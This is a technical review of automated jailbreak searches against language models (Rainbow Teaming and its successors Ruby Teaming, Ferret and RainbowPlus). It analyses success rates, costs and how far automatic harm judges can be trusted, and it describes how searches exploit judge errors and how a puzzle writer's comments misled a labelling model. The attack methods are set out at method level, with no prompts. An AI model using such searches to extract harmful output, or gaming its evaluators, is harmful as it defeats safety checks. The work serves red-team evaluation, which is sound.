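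It would be easy to misread 92% as the chance that an attack gets through. What it means is that the search found at least one working attack for 92 of the 100 combinations, after an average of about 320 candidates per cell. Suppose a target refuses 99% of all candidates, each independently of the others. The chance that at least one of 320 succeeds is

1 − 0.99^320 = 96%

A target that almost always refuses could therefore still have a nearly full map of breaches. The figure measures what a persistent attacker with a large budget can find, and is only weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

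High final rates also make it hard to tell target models apart. The Llama models were the most robust of the four, but they differ from the other two by only about six cells. A tester could instead compare how many iterations the search needs to reach a given rate, say 50%, on each model, because that number still varies when the search eventually succeeds in nearly every cell.

The results were much lower when the search couldn't choose its own requests. JailbreakBench is a public list of 100 specific harmful behaviours, and the team generated ten attacks for each. For comparison, they ran PAIR, an earlier method in which a language model repeatedly revises an attack on one given request, with the same mutator. They asked the target to respond four times to each attack and counted a success if any response was harmful:

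| | Attacks | Successes (Llama Guard) | Behaviours (Llama Guard) | Successes (JailbreakBench classifier) | Behaviours (JailbreakBench classifier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 1,000 | 66 | 41 | 8 | 7 |
| PAIR | 2,000 | 14 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR with half as many attacks, and its attacks were more varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.51 against 0.74. Its lead is smaller in one comparison, because a published version with a different mutator had succeeded on four behaviours according to the JailbreakBench classifier. Still, 66 successes in 1,000 attacks is a rate of 6.6%, and 8 successes is less than 1%, both far below 92%.

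The freedom to choose requests probably explains a good part of this difference. In the ordinary grid, any request about fraud can fill a fraud cell, including a fairly mild one that the target is more willing to answer. JailbreakBench specifies the harm, and its classifier is evidently strict. The search may also have made fewer attempts per attack, because it had 1,000 attacks to improve instead of 100.

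Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that their search is less likely to produce an attack for a specific behaviour, which they say makes it less useful to malicious users. It also means that a breached fraud cell doesn't show a safety team that the target will help with the particular fraud the team worries about. A team with a list of specific harms should put them on an axis of the grid, as in the JailbreakBench experiment, and expect to find fewer breaches.

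### Does reusing earlier attacks help?

On Llama 2-chat 7B, the full method beat both the version that wrote every attack from scratch and the one that rewrote attacks only within their own cells, whether GPT-4 or Llama Guard was the judge. Samvelyan and colleagues show the results as curves and don't give the final values in the text, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

The version that writes from scratch is the cleaner comparison because, according to Samvelyan, it differs from the full method only in that the mutator doesn't see the parent. The full method's advantage must then come from the parent's text, which may supply a frame that already works, wording that the target tolerates, or a combination of tricks that the mutator wouldn't produce in a single attempt.

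The version that stays within cells seems to remove both the movement between cells and the preference for weak ones. The search picks parents with equal probability, so it no longer favours weak cells if every candidate stays in its parent's cell. Late in a run, with 92 cells at a fitness of 0.95 and eight at 0.1, the full method would send almost every candidate to the eight weak cells, while this version would send them only 8%. The similarity filter may also reject more candidates in this version, since a rewrite for the same topic and style tends to stay close to the original. Some of the gap may therefore come from wasted attempts rather than from the lack of movement between cells. A version that chose parents from low-fitness cells more often, and kept their mutations in the same cells, would separate the two effects.

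Before Rainbow Teaming, Samvelyan and others built a related MAP-Elites search for positions in a football simulation where TiZero, a trained team of AI players, makes mistakes. Two axes of the grid divide the pitch into 160 areas by the ball's location, and the third lists other AI players that may do better from the same position. A mutation shifts the players and the ball slightly at random. A comparison version kept the grid but generated every position from scratch.

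The two versions did about equally well at first, but the one that reused earlier positions did better later. This is presumably because an archive is of little use until it contains some good solutions. If jailbreak searches behave the same way, reuse will matter less in a short run. A tester who can try only four or five candidates per cell, as in some of the searches in the previous section, may gain little from it.

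### What a run costs

Samvelyan and colleagues measure the cost in calls to a language model. Each call handles a batch of texts, 16 in most of their experiments:

| Model | Calls per iteration | Calls in 2,000 iterations | Texts at 16 per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutator | 2 | 4,000 | 64,000 |
| Target | 1 | 2,000 | 32,000 |
| Judge | 4 | 8,000 | 128,000 |
| Total | 7 | 14,000 | 224,000 |

The last column is an estimate. It is too high if the search doesn't replace the candidates that the filter rejects, since these never reach the target or the judge. It would double if the batch size was 32, the value in the paper's list of settings. The estimate also leaves out Llama Guard, which has to score every new elite, and GPT-4, which measures the success rate.

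The team had between 128 and 256 A100 graphics processors, and a run typically took around two days, though they often used more machines to shorten it. They don't say how many processors a single run used, so we can't calculate the processor hours per run from these figures. The number of texts is more useful for a tester who pays for each call to a commercial model. A third axis would add one more rewrite per candidate.

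A full run produces 100 attacks, which comes to about 2,240 generated texts for each attack in the final archive. The search discards much that could still be useful, since an elite replaced late in the run may well be a successful attack, only slightly less harmful than its replacement. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest also collecting attacks from earlier stages of the archive, which they think could make the final dataset about ten times as large. This takes almost no extra work if the tester saves every elite from the start, along with its response and the iteration in which it entered.

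The judge accounts for more than half of the calls because it makes each comparison four times, twice in each order. If one call per comparison were accurate enough, a run would need 8,000 calls instead of 14,000.

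## Deciding which attack is better: comparisons, scores and judge errors

The judge in Rainbow Teaming decides each contest for a cell by picking the more harmful of two responses. Its instructions list what makes a response more harmful, such as step-by-step directions for a crime, and what makes it less harmful, such as a refusal or a harmless alternative. Language models tend to favour a response for its position in the prompt, so Samvelyan and colleagues present each pair twice in each order and take a majority vote. If a judge always picked the first response, its bias would cancel out in a 2–2 tie.

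The alternative is to score each response separately. A classifier such as Llama Guard estimates the probability that the response is unsafe, and the candidate replaces the cell's elite if its score is higher.

### What comparisons and scores are each good at

Scoring takes less compute, since it uses one classifier call per response instead of four comparisons. It also runs in parallel, because a response's score doesn't depend on any other response. If ten candidates in a batch compete for the same cell, a comparison judge has to compare them one at a time, each against the latest winner. RainbowPlus and Ferret, two later variants of Rainbow Teaming, use scores.

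A classifier's score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. Once an elite scores 1.0, no candidate can replace it, even if the elite's response is a vague paragraph and the candidate's is a detailed plan. The classifier would give both the same score, but a comparison judge can still tell them apart.

Scores can also be too coarse below the maximum. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different numbers. Across 7,000 pairs of answers, the two scores were equal 60% of the time, while direct comparison ended in a tie only 4% of the time. In the 3,662 pairs where the scores were equal but the reference ratings favoured one answer, direct comparison picked that answer 78.5% of the time. The data came from ordinary chats, not jailbreaks, but updating a cell also means choosing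 between two responses.

Comparisons have a different weakness, which is that an irrelevant difference between two answers can decide the winner. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had four open models judge pairs of answers. They then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and had the models judge again. The preference flipped to the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, but in only 9% of cases when the models scored each answer separately. In another test, both answers followed the instructions equally well. The scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while the comparisons tied on only 2% to 7%, even though the judges could declare a tie.

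These two results are compatible because a comparison reveals small real differences but also tends to produce a winner when neither answer is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that when the same judge's scores for two answers were almost equal, the winner often changed when the comparison was repeated. Rainbow Teaming's safety judge cannot declare a tie. Replacing one response with an equally harmful one does little damage, but over many replacements the archive could drift towards attacks whose responses merely sound more assertive.

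### What happened when Rainbow Teaming used scores

Samvelyan and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 2-chat 7B. One version of the search used the comparison judge, and the other replaced an elite whenever Llama Guard gave the new response a higher probability of being unsafe. They then measured the success rates of both archives with Llama Guard and with GPT-4.

The score-based version did better when judged by Llama Guard, whose scores it had optimised, and worse when judged by GPT-4. Its archive soon stopped changing because the Llama Guard scores had reached their maximum, while the comparison version kept replacing elites. The paper shows these results as curves without final figures, and notes that the score-based attacks also looked worse when read.

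The most likely explanation for this result is that the score-based search found responses that Llama Guard wrongly classifies as unsafe. If the search had really found more harmful responses, GPT-4 should have rated its archive higher too. A difference in strictness doesn't explain the result, since a stricter judge would normally lower both success rates without changing their order. The judges' definitions don't explain it either, because Llama Guard's is narrower, and nearly every response that meets it should also meet GPT-4's.

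*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of stories about AI systems that found unintended solutions, includes Samvelyan's first-hand account of the problem. The team originally selected attacks by score. Some mutated attacks were so unusual that they confused the classifier as well as the target, and it began to mark safe responses as unsafe. The archive filled with attacks that didn't work, so the team switched to comparisons.

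The search can accumulate false successes even if the mutator isn't designed to fool the judge. It tests thousands of candidates and keeps those with the highest scores, and a misjudged response can score as high as a harmful one. Once a false success holds a cell with a score of 1.0, no other candidate can displace it. The search may also pick it as a parent, which can spread the same judge error to other cells.

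Samvelyan and colleagues take the continued updates in the comparison version as evidence that its attacks kept improving. The updates are weaker evidence than the GPT-4 result, because a judge that must pick a winner will keep replacing elites even when nothing improves. If all four votes were coin flips and a 2–2 tie kept the old elite, a new candidate would still win 31% of the time (5 in 16). The experiment also tested only one model, from 2023, and no humans labelled the two archives.

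Llama Guard also has some influence on the comparison version, because its scores steer the search towards weak cells. The search does not use GPT-4, so GPT-4's success rates are more trustworthy than Llama Guard's.

### How well the judges agree with people

To check both judges, four of the researchers labelled 100 responses from archives for Llama 2-chat 7B and 70B. They didn't know what success rate to expect:

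| | Success rate | Agreement with a human | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 70% | 83% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 81% | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard | 77% | 78% | 0.44 |

Some agreement is due to luck. Two people who each labelled 70% of responses as harmful at random would agree 58% of the time. The last column, an estimate from the published averages, corrects for this:

agreement beyond chance = (agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

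Chance-corrected agreement is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by luck and 1 when they agree perfectly. Samvelyan and colleagues conclude that both models are good substitutes for human judges. The corrected scores support this for GPT-4, which agrees with people almost as well as they agree with each other, but less so for Llama Guard. The human judges disagreed on about one response in six, so no judge could match all of them.

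The two judges' results differ much more when the target's instructions stress safety. With those instructions, GPT-4 classified 51% of the attacks on Llama 2-chat 7B as successful, and Llama Guard classified 74% as successful. Without them, the figures were 92% and 95%. The paper doesn't explain the gap, but a target instructed to be safe may give more answers that mix some help with warnings, which judges can reasonably classify differently.

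A separate experiment on cybersecurity shows what can happen when the same kind of judge both steers the search and measures the result. The grid combined ten tactics used in cyberattacks with ten prompt lengths. During the search, Llama 2-chat 70B examined each response first and CodeLlama 34B then decided whether it was malicious, following the method of a benchmark called CyberSecEval. The team used CyberSecEval again to evaluate the finished archives, and had human experts check one archive per target:

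| Target | Success rate (CyberSecEval) | Success rate (human experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 100% | 80% |

The automatic evaluation did not show a difference between the targets that the experts found. They rejected 20% of the successes for the two larger models, but only 6% to 8% for the smaller ones. The two larger models were also the judges. Perhaps a model is worse at judging its own responses, or perhaps larger models write harmless answers that look malicious. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

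The choice of judge made an even bigger difference in the JailbreakBench experiment, where Llama Guard counted 66 successes for Rainbow Teaming and the JailbreakBench classifier counted only 8. Rainbow Teaming beat PAIR according to both judges, so its lead is more credible than either count. But even rankings can depend on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same responses and found that the choice of evaluator and cut-off could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model appeared more robust.

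In the JailbreakBench experiment, an attack counted as a success if Llama Guard flagged any of four responses, so each attack had four chances of a false alarm. If Llama Guard wrongly flagged just 1.7% of harmless responses, about 66 of 1,000 attacks would count as successes even if the target never gave a harmful answer. However, the same error rate would also have produced about 130 successes among PAIR's 2,000 attacks, and only 14 were counted. False alarms could therefore explain most of Rainbow Teaming's 66 successes only if they were much more common in responses to its attacks than in responses to PAIR's.

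The JailbreakBench judge can also be too lenient. In *RASET* (2026), which compares automatic judges with human majority votes, both that judge and Llama Guard 4 overestimated success, largely because they accepted garbled or useless text as harmful. Requiring a quality score of at least 4 out of 5 brought the verdicts closest to the human ones. Requiring a 5 removed all the false successes but rejected more harmful responses that weren't fully detailed.

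### Why searching makes judge errors worse

The share of flagged attacks that really worked, called the judge's precision, depends on how often attacks on the target succeed. *Agentic Security* (2026) calculates it with Bayes' rule:

precision = *πη* ÷ (*πη* + (1 − *π*)*φ*)

Here *π* is the share of attempts that truly succeed, *η* is the share of true successes that the judge catches, and *φ* is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags.

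Two judges illustrate the effect. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares a combination of three evaluators with 600 human labels. The combination caught 76.4% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. *Agentic Security* estimates that simple programs that look for typical phrases catch about 90% but wrongly flag about 30%. In one of its own tests, most of the reported jailbreaks were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The formula gives these precisions:

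| Attempts that truly succeed | Three evaluators | Phrase matching |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 75% |
| 10% | 79% | 25% |
| 1% | 25% | 3% |

The same three evaluators are almost always right about a weak target, but on a target where attacks succeed 1% of the time, three in four of the successes they report would be false. Reported successes therefore become less reliable as models become safer.

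A score-based archive makes this worse because one false alarm is enough to fill a cell. With 320 candidates per cell, as in Rainbow Teaming, and a false-alarm rate of 2.3%, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.977^320 = 99.9%

The judge's false alarms could make nearly every cell look breached even if the target never gave a harmful answer. A false-alarm rate of just 0.1% would wrongly mark 27% of cells as breached. This assumes that errors are independent, and the real figure would be lower if the target kept repeating a refusal that the judge recognises.

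Error rates also vary between risk categories, which distorts the map. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly flagged 7.6% of harmless responses about chemical threats but less than 3% in every other area. They missed 33% of real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. On a grid with these categories, the model would look more vulnerable than it is on chemical threats and less vulnerable than it is on biology.

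*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the kind of responses that a search tends to keep. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, collected responses that one automatic judge had marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the counts and the spread of ratings support this reading.) The share depends on how many responses came from each attack method, but the human standard was fairly lenient, since partial compliance counted as harmful and the information didn't have to be correct.

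The researchers then tested four other judges on a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, these judges were only slightly more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, and changing one judge's cut-off didn't solve the problem. Judges may do better on ordinary responses, because the first judge had already removed the easy refusals from this set. But an archive also consists of responses that a judge has already selected.

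The Best-of-N attack sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates as most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. More optimisation didn't reliably help, as human ratings of harmfulness stayed largely flat over the course of the attacks.

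However, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) found that the choice of judge guiding the attacker made no difference to success rates when the attacker had many attempts. But that judge only gave feedback. In a quality-diversity search, the judge also determines which attacks are kept, so its mistakes can leave a wrongly scored attack in the archive or remove one that worked.

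### Checking the judge

A tester should first decide what counts as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) distinguish the standard that matters, such as an expert's reading of a company's safety policy, from the judge used to approximate it. They point out that a definition of success can be precise and still useless, such as one that counts every response containing the word "hibiscus". The judge can also err more often on one model than another. The evaluators in *AI Security Leaderboard* had a false-alarm rate of 4.6% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and below 3% on every other model, so a small difference in success rates between two models may come from the judge's errors.

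What the judge reads also matters. Dharna and colleagues describe a MAP-Elites search for programming puzzles in which one model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. In a run that started with only three puzzles, the writer began to add comments that described simple code as requiring advanced skills. The labeller relied on these comments, so mislabelled puzzles filled most of the archive. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeller only the code.

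Rainbow Teaming's judge has similar protection because it reads only the responses, but this also means it can't detect when an attack already contains the harmful material and only requests a translation. *GPT-Red* (2026), which trains an attacker by reinforcement learning, rejects such attacks with a separate filter because they give the user nothing new. A tester could add the same filter to a search while still keeping the attack text from the judge that compares responses.

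The final results should not rest only on the judge that guided the search. *REPRO* (2026) reports success rates of 100% for an evolutionary search but acknowledges that the judge that scored the results had also guided the search. Its additional checks found no false successes, but the paper says they can't put an upper limit on the share of successes that are false. It recommends using a judge that takes no part in the search, along with human labels for a sample.

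*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses a fast scorer to guide the attack and a separate panel of five models from different companies to judge every apparent success. A success counts only if at least four of the judges confirm it. An earlier panel had three judges, but one of them confirmed 99% to 100% of the cases, so its vote added almost no information. A tester can look for this problem by checking how often each judge confirms a success.

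A second judge can score stored responses, so the attacks don't have to be run again. *AgentRedBench* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to re-judge 178 stored attempts in which Claude Haiku had been both attacker and judge. In 92.1% of cases, the two models agreed on whether there was harm. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm where Haiku had found none, so a search's own judge doesn't always exaggerate success.

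Running the second judge on copies of the archive saved during the search is also useful. If the first judge's success rate keeps rising while the second's stays flat or falls, the search is probably exploiting the first judge, as in the Rainbow Teaming experiment. The second judge's results shouldn't be used to adjust the search, because that judge would gradually lose its independence.

Adding more judges doesn't replace human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found types of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong. A 100-cell archive is small enough for people to read in full, and Samvelyan and colleagues labelled their 100 responses in one session. The readers shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, and at least two of them should label the same responses to show how often people disagree.

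For a larger collection, a tester can sample both successes and failures from each risk category. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) sampled equal numbers of each and found that its two judges agreed with the human check 94% and 98% of the time. All the errors were failed attacks that a judge had marked as successes. Because marked successes made up half of each sample, 12% of them were false for one judge and 4% for the other.

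Any adjustment to the judge needs a test on new examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's instructions on 15 code directories until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time.

The tester can also use the human sample to correct the reported success rate. Suppose a judge counts 1,400 of 1,500 attacks as successful, and people confirm 80 of a random 100 of these. The corrected number is 1,400 × 0.8 = 1,120, so the success rate falls from 93% to 75%. With a sample of this size, the true number could plausibly be between about 1,000 and 1,200. This correction removes only false successes. To estimate how many working attacks the judge missed, the tester would also need people to check some of the 100 attacks the judge counted as failures.

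## Later changes to the archive search: memory, faster scoring and several attacks per cell

Rainbow Teaming keeps no record of the attacks it replaces, can take a long time to fill its grid with working attacks, and stores only one attack per cell. Ruby Teaming, Ferret and RainbowPlus are later versions meant to fix these weaknesses. Each team compared its method with its own rerun of Rainbow Teaming. These reruns used smaller models than the original and mostly scored much lower, so part of each reported gain may come from a weak baseline.

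### Ruby Teaming: a memory for each cell

In Rainbow Teaming, the mutator receives only the parent it is rewriting. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) also gives it the recent history of the destination cell. Whenever a candidate wins a cell, another model reads the attack and the response and writes a short critique of how well the attack drew out that cell's type of harm. Each cell stores its last three winners with their critiques, and the mutator receives these during its second rewrite, which adds the attack style.

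The target was Llama 2-chat 7B, from 2023, and Mistral 7B served as mutator, judge and critic. The grid had 11 risk categories and 10 styles. An attack counted as successful only if Llama Guard 2 classified the response as violating the risk category of the attack's cell. After up to 3,000 iterations, Ruby Teaming had found successful attacks for 81 of the 110 cells (74%), and the rerun of Rainbow Teaming had found them for 59 (54%).

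Of the 22 additional breaches, 13 were in two categories. The number of breached cells rose from 0 to 7 out of 10 in specialised advice, such as medical or legal advice, and from 3 to 9 in privacy. Five categories didn't change. The two categories may have gained most because the mutator tended to stray from their topics and the critiques, which discuss the cell's risk category, brought it back. Toh and colleagues didn't test the memory without critiques, so it isn't clear whether the memory or the critiques helped.

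They tested different memory sizes. After 1,000 iterations, the success rate was 62% with two stored attacks, 65% with three and 49% with four. They conclude that a larger memory isn't necessarily better. But it's hard to see why storing a fourth attack would lower the success rate by 16 points, and they report no repeated runs. If chance explains part of that drop, it may also explain part of the 20-point gain over Rainbow Teaming.

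Ruby Teaming also scored higher on a diversity index, 0.95 against 0.89. The index measures how evenly the successes are spread over the risk categories, so it rises almost automatically as a search succeeds in more cells of the grid. It doesn't measure whether the attacks differ from one another.

Finally, Toh and colleagues had GPT-4 write variations on the 81 successful attacks. This produced 271 new attacks without any further search, and about 165 of them (61%) worked.

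### Ferret: several candidates and a check on the category

Rainbow Teaming can be slow, and a small mutator often misses the intended risk category. *Ferret* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems. Its search picks a parent and a destination cell as before, but the mutator then writes several candidates for that cell. After the target responds, Llama Guard 2 sorts the candidates by risk category, and the search discards those that don't match the cell. A scoring function ranks the rest, and the best one replaces the cell's elite if it scores higher.

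Pala and colleagues tried four ways of ranking candidates. The first uses Llama Guard 2's probability that the response is unsafe. The second has Mistral 7B compare candidates in pairs until one is left. The third uses Mistral to remove candidates that are weaker than the elite and Llama Guard 2 to choose among the rest. The fourth uses a reward model trained to give more harmful results higher scores. To get its training data, the team ran a version of Rainbow Teaming with five candidates per iteration, ranked the candidates, and took 24,000 pairs from the rankings.

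The targets were Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, from 2023 and 2024. Llama Guard 2 again required the right risk category, while GPT-4 accepted any unsafe response:

| Share of the archive that succeeded | Llama 2 (Llama Guard 2) | Llama 2 (GPT-4) | Llama 3 (Llama Guard 2) | Llama 3 (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming, rerun | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
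| Ferret, Llama Guard 2 scores | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, comparisons | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
| Ferret, comparisons and scores | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

Most of the paper's headline gain on Llama 2, from 49% to 95%, comes from the category filter. Adding the filter to Rainbow Teaming brings the figure to 89%, which accounts for 40 of the 46 points. The test also favors the filter, because the same classifier does the filtering and measures the result. With GPT-4 as the judge, Ferret with the reward model is only three points better than plain Rainbow Teaming on Llama 2 and one point worse on Llama 3.

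Most attacks in the rerun therefore seem to have worked, but many produced the wrong kind of harm. In the violent crimes row on Llama 2, for example, GPT-4 classified nine of the ten attacks as successful and Llama Guard 2 classified none as successful. Such mismatches are a serious fault in the map for a tester who wants to know which risks a model is vulnerable to, and a filter is a simple way to reduce them.

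The reward model does help. With the filter alone, the success rate on Llama 2, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 92% to 81%, and with the reward model it was 95%. Ferret's attacks were thus both harmful and in the right category. Ranking attacks by Llama Guard 2's scores gave a perfect success rate when Llama Guard 2 was the judge and a much lower one when GPT-4 was. Samvelyan and colleagues found the same when they selected by score.

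Pala and colleagues also measured how long the search took to reach a given success rate on each judge:

| Success rate | Rainbow Teaming with filter | Ferret, reward model | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (Llama Guard 2) | 202 minutes | 112 minutes | 45% |
| 90% (Llama Guard 2) | 352 minutes | 299 minutes | 15% |
| 65% (GPT-4) | 176 minutes | 73 minutes | 58% |
| 80% (GPT-4) | 440 minutes | 416 minutes | 5% |

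Ferret's advantage is large at first and nearly disappears at the higher rates. Perhaps choosing the best of several candidates helps most in the easier cells, while in the hardest ones none of the candidates works. A tester with a small budget would gain the most from Ferret, but somebody first has to run a search and train the reward model.

### RainbowPlus: every attack above a threshold

Samvelyan and colleagues had suggested storing several attacks in a cell, since the size of the grid limits how many attacks a run can produce. Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025), in *RainbowPlus*, do this and replace comparisons with scores. One iteration works like this:

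1. Pick a parent at random from all the stored attacks.
2. Pick a destination cell at random, with the same chance for every cell.
3. Have the mutator write a batch of candidates for that cell, 20 in the main experiments.
4. Filter out candidates that overlap too much with the parent, with the same BLEU limit of 0.6 as in Rainbow Teaming.
5. Send the rest to the target and score each response separately.
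6. Add every candidate with a fitness above 0.6 to the cell, and remove nothing.

The fitness comes from Llama Guard 3 1B, a small classifier that labels a response "safe" or "unsafe":

fitness = probability of "unsafe" = 1 − probability of "safe"

If *G*(*z*) is the set of attacks in cell *z*, the update rule is:

new *G*(*z*) = old *G*(*z*) ∪ {candidates with fitness > 0.6}

Step 2 gives every cell the same chance, so the search makes no extra attempts in cells where nothing has worked yet. A cell with 200 attacks supplies 200 times as many parents as a cell with one, so new candidates mostly descend from attacks in the easiest cells.

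**The cost argument.** Dang and colleagues compare their method with a version of Rainbow Teaming that stores several attacks per cell but still uses comparisons. In that version, a candidate must beat every attack already in the cell. The first addition takes one comparison, the second takes two, and so on. Adding *M* attacks to each of *N* cells therefore requires

comparisons = *N* × (1 + 2 + … + *M*) = *N* × *M*(*M* + 1) ÷ 2

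With scores, each candidate needs only one evaluation, or *N* × *M* in total. For 100 cells and 100 additions per cell, that is 10,000 evaluations instead of 505,000 comparisons. The number of evaluations grows linearly with *M*, while the number of comparisons grows quadratically.

The calculation is correct, but Samvelyan and colleagues never ran the quadratic version. Their search keeps one attack per cell and compares each candidate only with that stored attack, so the number of comparisons also grows linearly. A search that stored many attacks could stay linear too, by comparing each candidate only with the weakest of them. RainbowPlus reduces the original's computation by a constant factor, because it makes one call to a small classifier where Rainbow Teaming makes four calls to a large judge, and it can score a whole batch at once.

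**The comparison with Rainbow Teaming.** The main experiment used four open models from 2024 and six public datasets of harmful questions, which supplied the starting prompts. Each search ran for 1,000 iterations on a 100-cell grid, and Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger version of the classifier that guided RainbowPlus, measured the success rates. The ranges below cover the six datasets:

| Target | Rainbow Teaming, rerun | RainbowPlus, all attacks | RainbowPlus, best attack per cell | Hours (Rainbow Teaming, RainbowPlus) |
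|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36–47% | 70–76% | 82–90% | 14.8, 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3–14% | 40–87% | 66–91% | 1.2, 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29–32% | 79–87% | 90–94% | 8.8, 4.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 54–64% | 87–89% | 96–97% | 2.5, 6.6 |

RainbowPlus had the higher success rate in all 24 combinations of target and dataset. It was faster on two targets and slower on the other two, though it tried many more candidates.

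The paper's abstract reports 10,418 attacks and a success rate of 95.55% on Ministral, but these numbers are for different sets of attacks. The full archive held an average of 10,418 attacks across the six datasets. The 95.55% is the success rate on one dataset when only the attack with the highest fitness in each cell is counted. The full archive's success rate on that dataset was 87.39%.

Even that rate isn't comparable with Rainbow Teaming's. Rainbow Teaming keeps the best attack in every cell even if it fails, and each failure lowers its success rate. RainbowPlus stores only attacks that the small Llama Guard scored above 0.6. Its success rate therefore measures how often the larger Llama Guard agrees with the smaller one, and a cell where every candidate failed doesn't lower it. Comparing the number of breached cells out of 100 would be fairer.

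A test of different thresholds on Llama 2 7B, with 50 iterations and 10 candidates in each, illustrates the effect. The last column multiplies the two before it:

| Threshold | Attacks kept | Success rate (share of attacks kept) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 210 | 66% | 139 |
| 0.4 | 159 | 81% | 129 |
| 0.6 | 133 | 89% | 118 |
| 0.8 | 102 | 94% | 96 |

A stricter threshold raises the success rate but loses about a third of the successful attacks. Dang and colleagues recommend 0.6 as a compromise. A tester who plans to check every attack with a second judge could set the threshold lower and discard the failures.

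**A hundred times as many attacks.** The comparison of 10,418 attacks with 100 says little about the quality of the search. A 100-cell archive with one attack per cell can't hold more than 100, however many the search finds. RainbowPlus also wrote up to 20,000 candidates in 1,000 iterations, whereas Dang and colleagues define standard Rainbow Teaming as writing one per iteration. They varied the batch size on Llama 2 7B, again over 50 iterations:

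| Candidates per iteration | Candidates in total, at most | Attacks kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 5 | 250 | 67 | 27% |
| 10 | 500 | 120 | 24% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 277 | 28% |
| 30 | 1,500 | 429 | 29% |

About a quarter of the candidates pass the threshold whatever the batch size, so the archive grows roughly in proportion to the number of candidates.

A large archive can still be useful, especially as training data, if its attacks differ from one another. Dang and colleagues report a diversity score (1 minus Self-BLEU, a measure of overlap in wording) of about 0.84 for both methods on most targets. But they measured it only on the best attack from each cell, because Self-BLEU takes a long time to compute for thousands of texts. The pseudocode compares a candidate only with its parent, not with the attacks already in the cell, so a cell could fill with near-copies.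 A tester can check for this by measuring the overlap among, say, 50 random attacks from the same cell.

On HarmBench, a public list of 400 harmful requests, RainbowPlus had to work on given requests. It ran one iteration of 10 candidates for each request, and a request counted as one success if any of its attacks succeeded. The success rate averaged 81.1% over 12 models. The strongest of nine competing methods was AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds up a library of jailbreak strategies as it works, with 77.2%.

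Nearly all of this lead comes from Llama 2 7B, on which RainbowPlus reached 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo 36.3%. Without that model, their averages are 81.3% and 80.9%. Dang and colleagues took the other methods' results on the ten open models from earlier publications, so differences in judging may account for some of the gaps.

Those ten models are all from 2023. RainbowPlus did much worse on the other two, which are commercial models. On GPT-4o mini it succeeded on 29.0% of requests, compared with 26.8% for AutoDAN-Turbo. On GPT-4.1 Nano it succeeded on 6.0%, compared with 20.5%. Dang and colleagues think the lack of a warm-up phase hurt RainbowPlus on GPT-4.1 Nano, since AutoDAN-Turbo started with strategies it had already learned.

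RainbowPlus is faster than AutoDAN-Turbo. An experiment took 1.45 hours on average with RainbowPlus and 13.50 hours with AutoDAN-Turbo, not counting the time to train AutoDAN-Turbo's attacker. For a tester with a single graphics processor and a fixed list of requests, getting similar results in about a ninth of the time is probably the best reason to choose RainbowPlus.

### Why the reruns score lower than the original

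Samvelyan and colleagues reported success rates of about 92% or more for Rainbow Teaming on all their targets. The three reruns used different models for nearly every role:

| | Mutator | Judge during the search | Target | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2 70B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 92% (GPT-4), 95% (Llama Guard) |
| Toh and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 54% (Llama Guard 2) |
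| Pala and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2-chat 7B | 92% (GPT-4), 49% (Llama Guard 2) |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | the target itself | four models from 2024 | 3–64% (Llama Guard 3) |

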